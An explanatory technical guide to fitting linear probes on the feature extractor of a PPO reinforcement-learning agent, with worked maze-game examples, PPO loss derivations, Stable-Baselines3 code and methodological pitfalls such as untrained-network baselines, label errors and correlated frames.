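# Probing the feature extractor of a PPO reinforcement-learning agent

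## The feature extractor in PPO and what a probe measures

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot, guided only by a numerical reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), and most open-source reinforcement-learning libraries now include a version. When the environment supplies images, the largest part of the network is usually a feature extractor (also called an encoder), a stack of layers that compresses each image into a list of a few hundred numbers. A much smaller part of the network then computes the action from that list.

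Nobody designs or labels the numbers that the feature extractor outputs. A probe is a small model that a researcher fits, with the agent's weights fixed, to predict a nameable property of the game from those numbers. If the probe succeeds on new frames, the numbers contain that property in a form the probe can use. Any further conclusion depends on how the agent computes the numbers and how training affects them.

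### From a game frame to an action

In an example game, a maze seen from above contains one key and one locked door. The agent has to walk onto the key, which then vanishes from the maze, and carry it to the door. Opening the door gives the only reward, which is 1, and ends the episode. The agent has five actions: moving in one of four directions, or waiting.

For Atari games, a standard test bed for agents that learn from images, PPO implementations shrink the screen to 84 × 84 pixels, convert it to grayscale and stack the last four frames so that the input contains motion. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) documents these steps in code. Applying them to the maze game gives an observation $o_t$ of 28,224 numbers. The grayscale conversion limits what any probe can find, because a red key and a green key of equal brightness reach the network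 as identical pixels.

The extractor $\phi$, with weights $\eta$, turns the observation $o_t$ into a feature vector $z_t = \phi_\eta(o_t)$. Atari agents usually use the "Nature" CNN, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across an image) named for a 2015 paper in *Nature*.

| Layer | Operation | Output shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | four grey frames | 4 × 84 × 84 | 28,224 |
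| Convolution 1 | 32 filters, 8 × 8, stride 4 | 32 × 20 × 20 | 12,800 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters, 4 × 4, stride 2 | 64 × 9 × 9 | 5,184 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters, 3 × 3, stride 1 | 64 × 7 × 7 | 3,136 |
| Linear | every input to every output | 512 | 512 |

A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, follows each layer. After the third convolution, each number still belongs to a place on a 7 × 7 grid laid over the screen, so a key in the top left corner changes the numbers for that corner. The linear layer, which holds about 95 per cent of the extractor's 1.68 million weights, combines the numbers from all places, so none of its 512 outputs corresponds to a particular corner unless training produces one that does.

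The other common extractor is the IMPALA residual network, which comes from a 2018 DeepMind system for distributed training. It has three stages with 16, 32 and 32 channels. Each stage applies a 3 × 3 convolution, halves the height and width by max-pooling (keeping the largest value in each neighbourhood), and then applies two residual blocks. Each block adds its input to the output of two 3 × 3 convolutions. The network has fifteen convolutions in total, compared with three in the Nature CNN. On the 64 × 64 colour frames of Procgen, OpenAI's set of sixteen games with procedurally generated levels, the last stage outputs 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 numbers, and a linear layer reduces them to 256. With roughly 620,000 weights, the network is smaller than the Nature CNN despite being deeper, because its final linear layer has far fewer inputs and outputs.

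Two heads read $z_t$. The policy head computes one score per action and converts the scores into probabilities; the value head computes a single number:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid o_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_\pi z_t + b_\pi), \qquad V(o_t) = w_V^\top z_t + b_V .$$

The policy $\pi$ gives each action a probability in a given frame, such as 70 per cent for "left", and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. The value $V$ estimates the reward still to come, with later reward discounted. At the common discount of 0.99 per step, an agent 40 steps from opening the door should have a value of about 0.67.

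The advantage $\hat A_t$ measures how much better an action turned out than the value estimate $V$ predicted. PPO computes it from the one-step prediction error $\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$, where $R_t$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount. For example, if a step towards the key earns no reward but raises the value from 0.60 to 0.65, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ the error is 0.99 × 0.65 − 0.60, or about +0.04. The advantage is the sum of the errors from the current step onwards, with smaller weights on later steps.

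PPO trains on-policy, so the agent learns from data its current policy has just produced. In Schulman and colleagues' Atari experiments, the agent played eight copies of the game for 128 steps each. The algorithm trained on these 1,024 steps three times in batches of 256, then collected new steps with the updated policy. The extractor therefore learns only from frames the agent's own behaviour leads to.

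### The loss and its gradient into the extractor

PPO compares the new policy with the one that collected the data through the ratio $r_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)/\pi_{\theta_{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network. The policy term is

$$L_t^{CLIP} = \min\big(r_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the action "left" had probability 0.50 and turned out well. The term grows as the probability of "left" rises to 0.55 and is flat beyond that, so a single lucky step cannot change the policy much. If "left" had turned out badly, the term would be flat once its probability fell below 0.45.

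When the two heads share weights, the policy term needs company. Schulman and colleagues add a value term, the squared error $L_t^{VF} = (V(o_t) - V_t^{targ})^2$ against a target that the algorithm computes from the collected rewards, and an entropy bonus $S$, which is larger when the action probabilities are more even and so keeps the agent exploring. Written as a loss to minimise, the total is

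$$L = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[-L_t^{CLIP} + c_1 L_t^{VF} - c_2 S_t\big],$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the batch. Their Atari runs used $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0.01$.

All three terms depend on the extractor's weights $\eta$ only through $z_t$. By the chain rule, then, the gradient that reaches a shared extractor is the weighted sum of the gradients of the terms:

$$\nabla_\eta L = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[J_t^\top\big(-\nabla_{z} L_t^{CLIP} + c_1 \nabla_{z} L_t^{VF} - c_2 \nabla_{z} S_t\big)\Big], \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \eta}.$$

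With linear heads, the gradient of the value loss with respect to the extractor's output $z$ is $\nabla_z L_t^{VF} = 2\,(V(o_t) - V_t^{targ})\,w_V$, which is always a multiple of $w_V$. The gradient of the clipped policy objective is $\nabla_z L_t^{CLIP} = r_t \hat A_t\, W_\pi^\top (e_{a_t} - \pi)$, where $e_{a_t}$ has a 1 for the action taken and zeros elsewhere. On the flat part of the clipped term, this policy gradient is zero, so only the value and entropy terms contribute to the extractor's gradient for that step.

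In the maze game, the error signal at $z$ therefore spans at most five of 512 dimensions. The policy and entropy terms contribute at most four, because adding the same amount to all five scores leaves the softmax unchanged, and the value term contributes one. The heads' starting weights also affect the size of the signal. The ICLR Blog Track post reports that the official PPO code initialises the policy head at a scale of 0.01 and the value head at 1, which makes the policy term's gradient to the extractor a hundred times smaller at the first updates than a scale of 1 would.

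No term in this sum refers to keys, doors or any other property a person could name. Such properties can still get into $z$ as a by-product. If two frames differ only in whether the key is three or thirty steps away, and both produce the same $z$, the value head gives both the same estimate. That estimate is wrong for at least one of them, so the gradient tends to push their features apart. But encoding a single number, the steps left until the door opens, would correct the error just as well as encoding the key's location.

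*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) describes, as an extreme case, an agent on an assembly line that accepts or rejects parts. The most compact features that still support the best policy have two states, one for "accept" and one for "reject", and do not encode the part's shape. Real extractors have spare capacity and no loss term that forces such compression, so this is a limiting case rather than a prediction of what they will learn. It does show that an agent can play well without features for the things a human player would look at.

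### One extractor or two

The policy (the "actor") and the value estimate (the "critic") can share an extractor or use two complete, separate ones, $\phi_A$ and $\phi_C$. With separate extractors, $\phi_A$ receives gradients from the policy and entropy terms, and $\phi_C$ receives them only from the value term. The two extractors then influence each other only indirectly, mainly because the critic's estimates enter the advantages. Schulman and colleagues shared no weights for their simulated-robot tasks, which made $c_1$ irrelevant.

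Sharing one feature extractor between the policy and the value function saves computation, and it is common for image inputs, according to the documentation of DI-engine, an open-source library. However, the policy and value objectives can interfere with each other, which led Cobbe and colleagues to propose a variant of PPO in *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2021). Garcin and colleagues found that separate extractors learn measurably different information, so a probe result for one may not hold for the other.

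Anyone who probes an agent therefore has to check whether its policy and value networks share a feature extractor, and library defaults can be misleading. *Policy Networks*, a guide in the documentation for the PyTorch library Stable-Baselines3, states that PPO shares the extractor unless the user sets `share_features_extractor=False`. But for vector observations, such as joint angles, the extractor only flattens the input, so a probe on its output would be a probe on the raw observation, and a high score would not be evidence of learning.

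Two more details in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.policies* can mislead someone probing the extractor. With the Nature CNN, each head is a single linear layer on $z$, as in the formulas above, but with any other extractor class, including an IMPALA network, the default inserts two layers of 64 units between $z$ and each output, so the policy can respond to nonlinear combinations of the features in $z$. When a user asks for separate extractors, the `features_extractor` attribute still exists, but it refers to the actor's copy, and the critic's is `vf_features_extractor`.

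### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its standard form, for image classifiers. To apply it to the maze game, divide the screen into nine regions and label each frame with the region $y$ that holds the key. The probe is

$$\hat p(y \mid z) = \mathrm{softmax}(W z + b),$$

with a 9 × 512 matrix $W$ and nine biases, 4,617 parameters in all. Fitting it means choosing $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy over $n$ labelled frames,

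$$\mathcal{L}(W, b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \hat p(y_i \mid z_i), \qquad z_i = \phi_\eta(o_i),\ \eta \text{ fixed}.$$

This loss is low when the probe puts high probability on the correct region. For a continuous quantity, such as the distance to the key, the researcher drops the softmax and minimises the squared error instead.

The agent is frozen throughout. In practice, the researcher runs it, saves the pairs $(z_i, y_i)$ to disk and fits the probe on the saved file, so no gradient can flow back into $\eta$. If gradients did reach $\eta$, the labels would train the extractor to represent the key, and the probe would then detect information that its own fitting had added. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, which should measure a room's temperature without heating the room. Fitting the probe is also a convex problem with no inferior local minima, so a poor score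 is unlikely to be the result of bad luck in optimisation.

The frame already shows the key's position, and the extractor can only keep, lose or rearrange that information. A linear probe measures how the information is arranged in $z$, specifically whether one weighted sum per region is enough to pick out the right answer. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between information and its arrangement by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal printout of an image file. The printout contains more information, but nobody could interpret it quickly enough to escape the lion. A linear probe is a natural test here because a linear policy head has the same form, so if the probe can compute the key's region from $z$ in one step, the head could too.

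### Three claims that a probe score can run together

"The agent knows where the key is" can mean that the key's position is decodable from $z$, that training made it more decodable, or that the policy uses it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A probe's accuracy is direct evidence only for the first, which holds if the probe predicts the key's region on held-out frames better than always guessing the most common region.

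Probes do surprisingly well on untrained networks, so a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that training was responsible. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that random, untrained layers cut the probe's test error from 8 per cent to 2. Random filters still respond differently to a bright key on the left of the screen than to one on the right, and a probe can learn to use the difference. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the same effect in language models, where several studies decoded a good deal from randomised networks. To credit training, the researcher has to show that a probe does better on the trained extractor than on a random encoder, which has the same architecture but untrained weights.

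Even a property that training strengthened may have no effect on what the agent does. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing, because the researcher fits the probe separately from the model and the probe's score does not show how the model reaches its output. He describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the model's features.

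Something similar could happen in the maze game if the key lay in the top right corner in every training level. The agent could learn to walk to that corner without ever responding to the key, while a probe fitted on levels with the key elsewhere might still locate the key from $z$.

When the policy and value heads are linear, any change $d$ to the features with $W_\pi d = 0$ leaves every action probability unchanged. With five actions and 512 features, such changes form a space of at least 507 dimensions, and the differences in $z$ that the probe reads could lie entirely inside it. If the two heads share an extractor, the key's position might also affect only the value estimate, with $w_V^\top d$ large and $W_\pi d = 0$. The position would then be decodable, and training might well have made it easier to decode, but the agent's next action would be the same without it. Distinguishing these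 cases requires an intervention that deliberately changes $z$ and then measures the action probabilities and the value.

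## Choosing the layer, the labels and the frames

Before fitting a probe, a researcher has to choose which layer to read, which property to predict and which frames to collect. Mistakes in these choices rarely raise an error and usually produce a plausible score that measures something other than the trained agent.

### Reading features from a saved agent

In Stable-Baselines3, a policy's `extract_features` method returns the feature vector $z_t$. The sketch below runs eight copies of the maze game and records the features, the key's region and an episode number for 35,000 frames. The researcher has to write `make_maze`, which builds the game with the preprocessing used in training, and `key_region`, a method of the game that returns the key's region.

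```python
import numpy as np
import torch as th
from stable_baselines3 import PPO
from stable_baselines3.common.vec_env import DummyVecEnv, VecFrameStack

venv = VecFrameStack(DummyVecEnv([make_maze] * 8), n_stack=4)
venv.seed(10_000)                        # copy i starts from seed 10,000 + i
policy = PPO.load("maze_agent", env=venv).policy
policy.set_training_mode(False)

features, labels, episodes = [], [], []
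episode, next_id = np.arange(8), 8
obs = venv.reset()
for _ in range(4_375):
    with th.no_grad():
        x, _ = policy.obs_to_tensor(obs)
        z = policy.extract_features(x)   # scales the pixels, runs the CNN
    if isinstance(z, tuple):             # separate extractors:
        z = z[0]                         # 0 = actor, 1 = critic
    features.append(z.cpu().numpy())
    labels.append(venv.env_method("key_region"))
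    episodes.append(episode.copy())
    action, _ = policy.predict(obs)      # samples, as PPO does in training
    obs, _, done, _ = venv.step(action)
    for i in np.flatnonzero(done):
        episode[i], next_id = next_id, next_id + 1
```

These calls match release 2.9.0 of June 2026, the newest in Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog* (2026). Older scripts often call `extract_features` differently, because release 1.8.0 required the caller to name an extractor and release 2.2.1 made that argument optional. For an agent with separate extractors, Stable-Baselines3 now ignores the argument, prints a warning and returns the actor's and the critic's features as a pair. A script that passes the critic's extractor and keeps the first item therefore gets the actor's features.

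A loading mistake can also lead the researcher to probe an untrained network. `PPO.load` returns a new agent, so calling `model.load(...)` on an existing agent does not change that agent's weights, as Stable-Baselines3's *Examples* explains. If the researcher has just created that agent, its weights are still random. Probes often do well on untrained networks, so the score may not look wrong.

`extract_features` divides pixel values by 255 before passing them to the CNN. Calling `policy.features_extractor(x)` directly skips this division. In a network made of weighted sums, biases and ReLUs, multiplying the input by 255 is equivalent to dividing every bias by 255 and multiplying the output by 255. The features then come from a network with almost no biases instead of the one PPO trained. Dividing by hand before calling `extract_features` causes the opposite error, because the library divides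 again. Gymnasium's Atari setting `scale_obs` returns pixels between 0 and 1, so this setting has to be the same as in training.

Stable-Baselines3 does not automatically scale other inputs, such as joint angles. Many simulated-robot agents therefore train with the `VecNormalize` wrapper, which subtracts a running mean from each input, divides by a running standard deviation and clips the result to between −10 and 10. `model.save` does not store these statistics, so the researcher has to save them in a separate file, load them with `VecNormalize.load` and set `training = False`. Without that setting, the wrapper keeps updating the mean and deviation during collection, and the same joint angle produces different features at the start and the end of the dataset.

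In a typical case, described in *Trouble reproducing results*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user downloaded a published PPO agent for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The user put a new normalising wrapper around the environment and could not reproduce the published results. The maintainers replied that the user had not loaded the normalising statistics. Gymnasium's documentation likewise warns that its own wrapper normalises incorrectly when it is newly created or when the policy has changed recently.

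Frame stacking must also match the training set-up. `VecFrameStack` automatically detects the channel axis of images and joins the frames along it, whereas Gymnasium's `FrameStackObservation` adds a new axis. In a bug report listed on Good First Issue (2025), stacking two colour frames along a new axis gave a 2 × 3 × 64 × 64 array. Stable-Baselines3 no longer treated this array as an image, in which case it skips the division by 255. At the start of an episode, `VecFrameStack` fills the missing earlier frames with zeros, so the first three observations contain less motion than the rest.

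### Early maps or the final vector

With vector observations, $z$ is just the raw input, so the first learned features are in the two 64-unit layers after the extractor. `policy.mlp_extractor(z)` returns the second layer's output as a pair, one vector for the policy and one for the value. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog* (2023), release 1.8.0 removed the option of sharing these layers. A default PPO agent with vector observations therefore has no learned features used by both the policy and value heads, even though its extractor is set to be shared.

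When an observation combines an image with other numbers, the default extractor in Stable-Baselines3 passes the image through a CNN with 256 outputs and appends the other numbers unchanged, according to the library's guide to policy networks. If one of those numbers is the agent's health, a probe for health on the whole vector reads it directly from the input, so the probe should use only the CNN's 256 outputs.

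For image agents, the researcher can also read an earlier layer. PyTorch can run a function, called a hook, each time a chosen layer produces an output:

```python
maps = {}
def keep(module, inputs, output):
    maps["conv3"] = output.detach()      # frames x 64 x 7 x 7
policy.features_extractor.cnn[5].register_forward_hook(keep)
```

In the Nature CNN, `cnn[5]` is the ReLU after the third convolution. The hook runs whenever `extract_features` does, and that method scales the pixels correctly before passing them to the network.

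These maps keep the layout of the screen, so positions are usually easier to decode from them than from the final vector. Each of the 49 places in the third map depends on a 36 × 36 pixel patch of the screen, and neighbouring patches start eight pixels apart.

The drawback is that probes on the maps are larger, so they can memorise more of their training frames. A linear probe for nine regions has 4,617 parameters on $z$, 28,233 on the third map and 115,209 on the first. One remedy is to fit a single detector, with 64 weights and a bias, and apply it at each of the third map's 49 places to predict whether the key is there. Averaging each channel over the whole map also leaves only 64 inputs. This discards most of the information about position, which is acceptable for predicting whether the key is still in the maze but not where it is.

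The policy head reads only $z$, so claims about what the policy can use should be tested there. The maps help to find where a property disappears. If a probe can decode the key's position from the third map but not from $z$, the final linear layer has either discarded the position or rearranged it so that a weighted sum can't recover it. Other properties may become decodable only from $z$. For example, checking whether the key and the door are in the same row requires comparing two distant places. A weighted sum over the map can't do this in general, but the final layer can because it applies a ReLU to its weighted sums.

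### Where the labels come from

The simulator usually stores the key's coordinates, which makes it the most reliable source of labels. `env_method` calls a function inside every copy of the game, and `get_attr` reads a variable from each copy. For Atari games, the researcher can read the console's 128 bytes of memory through the emulator, and published annotations for 22 games list which byte holds which quantity. For other Atari games, the researcher has to find the right bytes by changing one thing on the screen and checking which bytes change.

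The coordinates in the game's memory may not match what is on the screen. When the agent picks up the key, the game may stop drawing it but leave its last coordinates in memory, so a frame with no key in it would still have a label such as "top left". The researcher should give such frames their own class or drop them. Drawing the labels on a few hundred frames and looking at them is a quick way to catch this kind of error.

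Labels can also be off by one frame when an episode ends. *Stable Baselines3 Documentation, Release 2.9.0* explains that parallel environments restart automatically, so the observation returned with the end-of-episode signal is already the first of the next episode. The `infos` dictionary returned with it still describes the old episode. Taking labels from `infos` therefore pairs the first frame of a new maze with the last state of the old one, which mislabels one frame in 40 if episodes last 40 steps. The sketch avoids this by calling `key_region` after the restart, when the game state matches the observation. The old episode's last observation is in `infos` under `terminal_observation`.

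Some labels can be computed only after the episode ends. To label each frame with the number of steps until the agent opens the door, the researcher works backwards from the end of the recording. This label depends on the agent's behaviour as well as the maze. The same frame might be 12 steps from the door when the trained agent plays and 900 steps from it in random play. If the time limit ended the episode, the number of steps remaining is unknown, and the researcher should exclude those frames. `TimeLimit.truncated` in `infos` identifies such episodes.

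By default, Stable-Baselines3's Atari wrapper signals the end of an episode each time the player loses a life, and the next `reset` may continue the same game. In Breakout, where the player has five lives, the bricks knocked out during earlier lives would still be missing. One game would be counted as five episodes, and a label such as the final score would cover play only up to the lost life. Setting `terminal_on_life_loss=False` makes each episode a full game.

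### Velocity and rare classes

A single frame shows where an enemy is but not which way it is moving. If an enemy moving left and an enemy moving right produce the same frame, they also produce the same $z$, and no probe can distinguish them. With stacked frames, the extractor receives several positions and can compute the difference between them. In the usual Atari set-up, each agent step covers four emulator frames, so the oldest and newest of four stacked frames are 12 emulator frames apart. Over those 12 frames, an object moving one pixel per frame across the original 160-pixel-wide screen shifts by about six pixels in the 84-pixel version, which is easily enough to detect.

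An agent with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, can track velocity without stacked frames. The researcher then has to probe that memory for velocity, because the CNN's output depends only on the current frame.

A probe on single frames may still predict velocity better than chance. If the agent always walks towards the key, the probe can predict its direction of movement from the positions of the agent and the key, without any information about motion. Testing the probe on pairs of frames with the same positions but different velocities would show whether it relies on this shortcut.

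Rare classes can also make a probe look better than it is. Suppose an enemy is visible in 2 per cent of 35,000 frames, or 700 of them. A probe that always answers "no enemy" is right 98 per cent of the time. The usual correction gives each class $c$ a weight in the loss of

$$w_c = \frac{n}{K\,n_c},$$

where $n$ is the number of frames, $K$ the number of classes and $n_c$ the number of frames in class $c$. Here each enemy frame gets a weight of 25 and every other frame about 0.51, so both classes count equally in total. The probabilities that such a probe outputs no longer match how often enemies appear, and its accuracy should be reported separately for each class.

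Weighting adds no information. If the 700 frames come from 12 encounters, the probe has only 12 independent examples to learn from, whatever their weights. Collecting more encounters is better, for instance by starting extra episodes in levels that contain an enemy. Researchers who copy rare frames to balance the classes should first separate the training and test data, or copies of the same frame can end up in both.

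### Which frames, and the visitation problem

On-policy data, which the agent collects by acting normally, is the natural starting point because most claims about an agent concern its features while it acts. PPO samples its actions during training, and `policy.predict` also samples them by default. With `deterministic=True`, the agent always takes its most likely action, so it visits fewer situations and, in a game with little randomness, may play almost the same episode every time.

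The disadvantage of on-policy data is that the agent's behaviour determines which combinations of events appear in it. Suppose an enemy is to the agent's right in 20 per cent of frames, and the agent always flees left in those frames and moves left in 5 per cent of the others. Of every 100 frames, 20 then have an enemy on the right and a move to the left, four have only a move to the left, and 76 have neither. Guessing "enemy on the right" whenever the agent moves left, and "not on the right" otherwise, is correct in 96 of the 100 frames. Always guessing "not on the right" is correct in 80, so the agent's move alone gives a recovery of 80 per cent.

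The move is visible to the extractor because the next stack of frames shows the agent moving left while the enemy is usually still on its right. A probe could therefore score well by using the agent's motion, even if the extractor had no features for the enemy. This is the visitation problem, in which the situations the agent visits make a property predictable from its own behaviour.

Random actions weaken the link. The table compares three datasets: on-policy play, play in which half of the agent's actions are replaced with random choices among the five actions, and fully random play. In all three, the enemy is assumed to be on the right in 20 per cent of frames.

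| Frames | Moves left, enemy on right | Moves left, otherwise | Accuracy from the move alone | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 100% | 5% | 96% | 80% |
| Half random actions | 60% | 12.5% | 82% | 10% |
| Random play | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0% |

But even fully random play does not prevent a probe from imitating the policy head. The policy head computes its preference for "left" from $z$, so in a frame with an enemy on the right, that preference is present in $z$ even when a random action replaces the policy's choice. A probe could therefore get close to 96 per cent on all three datasets this way, provided the policy's preferences stay the same.

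One test for this is to score the probe only on frames where the policy prefers "left". In the on-policy example, these are 24 of every 100 frames, and the enemy is on the right in 20 of the 24. A probe that uses only the policy's preference predicts "on the right" every time and scores 83 per cent. If the probe does clearly better than that, $z$ contains information about the enemy beyond the agent's choice of action. Another option is to predict a property that the action doesn't reveal, such as the enemy's distance.

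Random play seldom gets far in the game. A random player will rarely carry the key to the door, so the dataset will contain few frames from that part. Late in training, the extractor may also have received few frames like those from random play, so a low score may reflect unfamiliar input. A sensible default is a mixture in which the trained agent plays, takes ten random actions at unpredictable moments and then carries on. Some researchers collect more than one kind of data. For example, a study of agents that have to track a hidden automaton probes both on-policy and random play. It also helps to fit the probe on one kind and test it on the other, since a large drop in score suggests that the probe relied on the agent's habits.

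It is worth saving the observations as well as the features, because the researcher can then run exactly the same frames through a random encoder or a second agent. At 28,224 bytes each, 35,000 stacked observations take up about 1 GB.

### Splitting by episode and by level

Splitting individual frames at random puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. If 80 per cent of the frames go into the training set, a test frame has a 96 per cent chance that the frame just before or just after it is in the training set. The probe can then succeed by memorising neighbouring frames. Keeping all frames of an episode in the same set prevents this, which is why the sketch records an episode number.

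Splitting by episode is not enough when several episodes use the same level. If the dataset contains 50 mazes, each with the key in a fixed place, the probe can succeed by identifying the maze from its walls and memorising where its key was. Testing on mazes that were not in the probe's training data prevents this, so the researcher should record a level number with every frame and put all episodes of a level in the same split. It also matters whether the agent trained on those levels, because its features may work well only on mazes from its own training.

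### How many independent frames there are

Frames from one episode also repeat each other within the training set and within the test set. A standard formula estimates how many independent frames would fix an average equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}.$$

Here $r$ is the lag-one correlation, the correlation of the averaged quantity between consecutive frames. For 35,000 frames with $r = 0.98$, the result is 35,000 × 0.02 / 1.98, or about 350.

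The formula assumes that the statistics stay the same over time and that the correlation fades at a constant rate, so frames $k$ steps apart have correlation $r^k$. If the frames were independent, the variance of their average would be $\sigma^2/n$. Correlation with earlier and later frames multiplies this variance by $1 + 2(r + r^2 + \dots)$, which equals $(1+r)/(1-r)$. Dividing $n$ by this factor gives the formula.

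A test score depends on whether the probe's prediction for each frame is right or wrong. If the probe is right on 80 per cent of 35,000 independent frames, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. With an effective sample of 350 frames, it is about 2.1 points, so a three-point gap between two agents' scores on separate test sets could easily be chance.

The assumption of steady fading fails in the maze game, because the key stays where it is until the agent takes it and a new episode begins about every 40 steps. The formula still gives a correlation of 0.45 for frames 40 steps apart, although they usually belong to different episodes. If every episode has a new maze, 35,000 frames cover about 875 independent key positions, more than the formula gives. If the game has only 50 levels, there are 50 positions, however long the agent plays. A safer way to estimate the uncertainty is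 to draw whole levels at random from the test set, with replacement, recompute the score and repeat this many times.

Spacing the frames out helps more than recording longer runs of consecutive ones. Under the formula's assumptions, keeping every fiftieth of the 35,000 frames leaves 700, which are equivalent to about 330 independent frames, nearly the same as for the full set. Recording 35,000 frames at that spacing takes 1.75 million steps of play but gives the equivalent of about 16,000 independent frames.

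Too few frames can make a probe look successful on its own training data. tdhook's *TorchRL PPO Action Probing*, a tutorial for a Python library that reads network activations, probes an untrained PPO agent on a double-pendulum balancing task. It collects 100 frames, randomly assigns 80 individual frames to training and 20 to testing, and trains a probe on each layer to predict the agent's sampled action. The probes explain up to 47.5 per cent of the variance in the action on the training frames, but most do worse on the test frames than always predicting the average action.

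The tutorial attributes the poor test scores to the untrained weights and predicts better scores after training. The small sample and the choice of label are enough to explain much of the result. A regression with 32 features fitted to 80 frames explains, on average, about 40 per cent of the variance in those frames even when the labels are pure noise. The label here is the agent's sampled action, which is partly random, and no probe can predict the random part. Using the mean of the policy's action distribution as the label would remove that randomness, and collecting many more episodes would make the training scores less misleading.

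## Fitting the probe and scoring it against baselines

Once the features, labels and level numbers are saved, fitting a linear probe takes minutes on a laptop. Its accuracy means little until the researcher knows how well the same kind of probe does on raw pixels, on an untrained network's features, and with arbitrary labels.

### The fitting procedure

The researcher first assigns each level to a training, validation or test set, for example in a 60/20/20 split. The researcher then fits the probe's weights on the training levels, uses the validation levels to choose how strongly to penalise large weights, and reports the score on the test levels.

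The next step is to standardise the features by subtracting each feature's mean over the training frames and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the penalty treats all features alike. ReLU layers produce many features that are almost always zero, and these need a check. If a feature is positive in one training frame out of 10,000, its standardised value in that frame is about 100, and a test frame with a similar value could outweigh everything else. Dropping features that are active in fewer than one frame in 1,000 avoids the problem.

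For a class, such as the key's region, the probe is a logistic regression, which is the softmax model defined earlier plus a penalty. For a number, such as the distance to the key, it is a ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top z_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

A larger $\lambda$ keeps the weights smaller and makes the probe less able to fit chance patterns in the training frames. The usual score for a numerical label is $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does worse than predicting the average scores below 0.

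The researcher chooses $\lambda$ by trying values across several powers of ten and keeping the one that does best on the validation levels. Each encoder needs its own search because the penalty's effect depends on the variance of the features. With $n$ frames and a single feature of variance $v$, ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised weight by $nv/(nv+\lambda)$. For 10,000 frames and $\lambda = 100$, a feature with variance 1 keeps 99 per cent of its weight, and one with variance 0.001 keeps 9 per cent. Standardising gives every feature a variance of 1, but some combinations of correlated features still vary very little, and the penalty suppresses those.

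A penalty that suits a trained network can therefore make an untrained one look worse than it is. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) probed DINOv3, a vision network, for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The trained network had an $R^2$ of 0.88, while an untrained copy had 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with a tuned one.

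The code below carries out these steps for a class label, apart from dropping the rarely active features.

```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler

def split_levels(level, seed):           # level: one number per frame
    names, index = np.unique(level, return_inverse=True)
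    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    sets = rng.choice(["train", "val", "test"], len(names), p=[.6, .2, .2])
    return sets[index]

def probe_score(X, y, part):
    tr, va, te = (part == p for p in ("train", "val", "test"))
    fits = []
    for C in np.logspace(-5, 2, 8):      # small C = strong penalty
        probe = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(),
                              LogisticRegression(C=C, max_iter=2_000))
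        fits.append(probe.fit(X[tr], y[tr]))
    best = max(fits, key=lambda f: f.score(X[va], y[va]))
    return best.score(X[te], y[te])
```

Refitting a linear probe on the same data gives the same weights, but the seed still matters because it determines which levels go into each set. For a nonlinear probe, it also sets the starting weights. Repeating the fit with five or ten seeds shows how much the score depends on the seed.

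Refitting the probe with different seeds does not show whether another PPO run would give a similar result. To test that, the researcher has to train several agents and fit a new probe to each, since the 17th feature of one agent has no relation to the 17th feature of another. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained four copies of every model they probed in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, each from a different seed. Five agents with five probe seeds each give 25 scores but only five independent agents, so the researcher should average each agent's scores before computing the spread across agents.

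### Probes for spatial maps

For the third convolution's 7 × 7 map, a linear probe that predicts which of the 49 places holds the key has 153,713 parameters. The shared detector from the previous section, known as a 1 × 1 convolutional probe, needs only its 64 weights $w$, because a softmax over the places makes the bias unnecessary. With $h_{ij}$ for the channel values at each place, its predictions are

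$$s_{ij} = w^\top h_{ij}, \qquad \hat p(\text{key at } i,j) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k,l} e^{s_{kl}}} .$$

In PyTorch, this is `nn.Conv2d(64, 1, kernel_size=1, bias=False)` followed by a softmax over the places. If the maze can hold several keys or none, the researcher adds a bias and predicts "key" or "no key" separately at each place.

To match the layout of the map, the labels assign each key to the place whose patch has the nearest centre. The patches for the map's 49 places are centred 18, 26, 34 and so on up to 66 pixels from the edge of the 84-pixel screen. Because the patches overlap, one key can affect up to 25 places, so the probe has to distinguish a key in the middle of a patch from one near its border.

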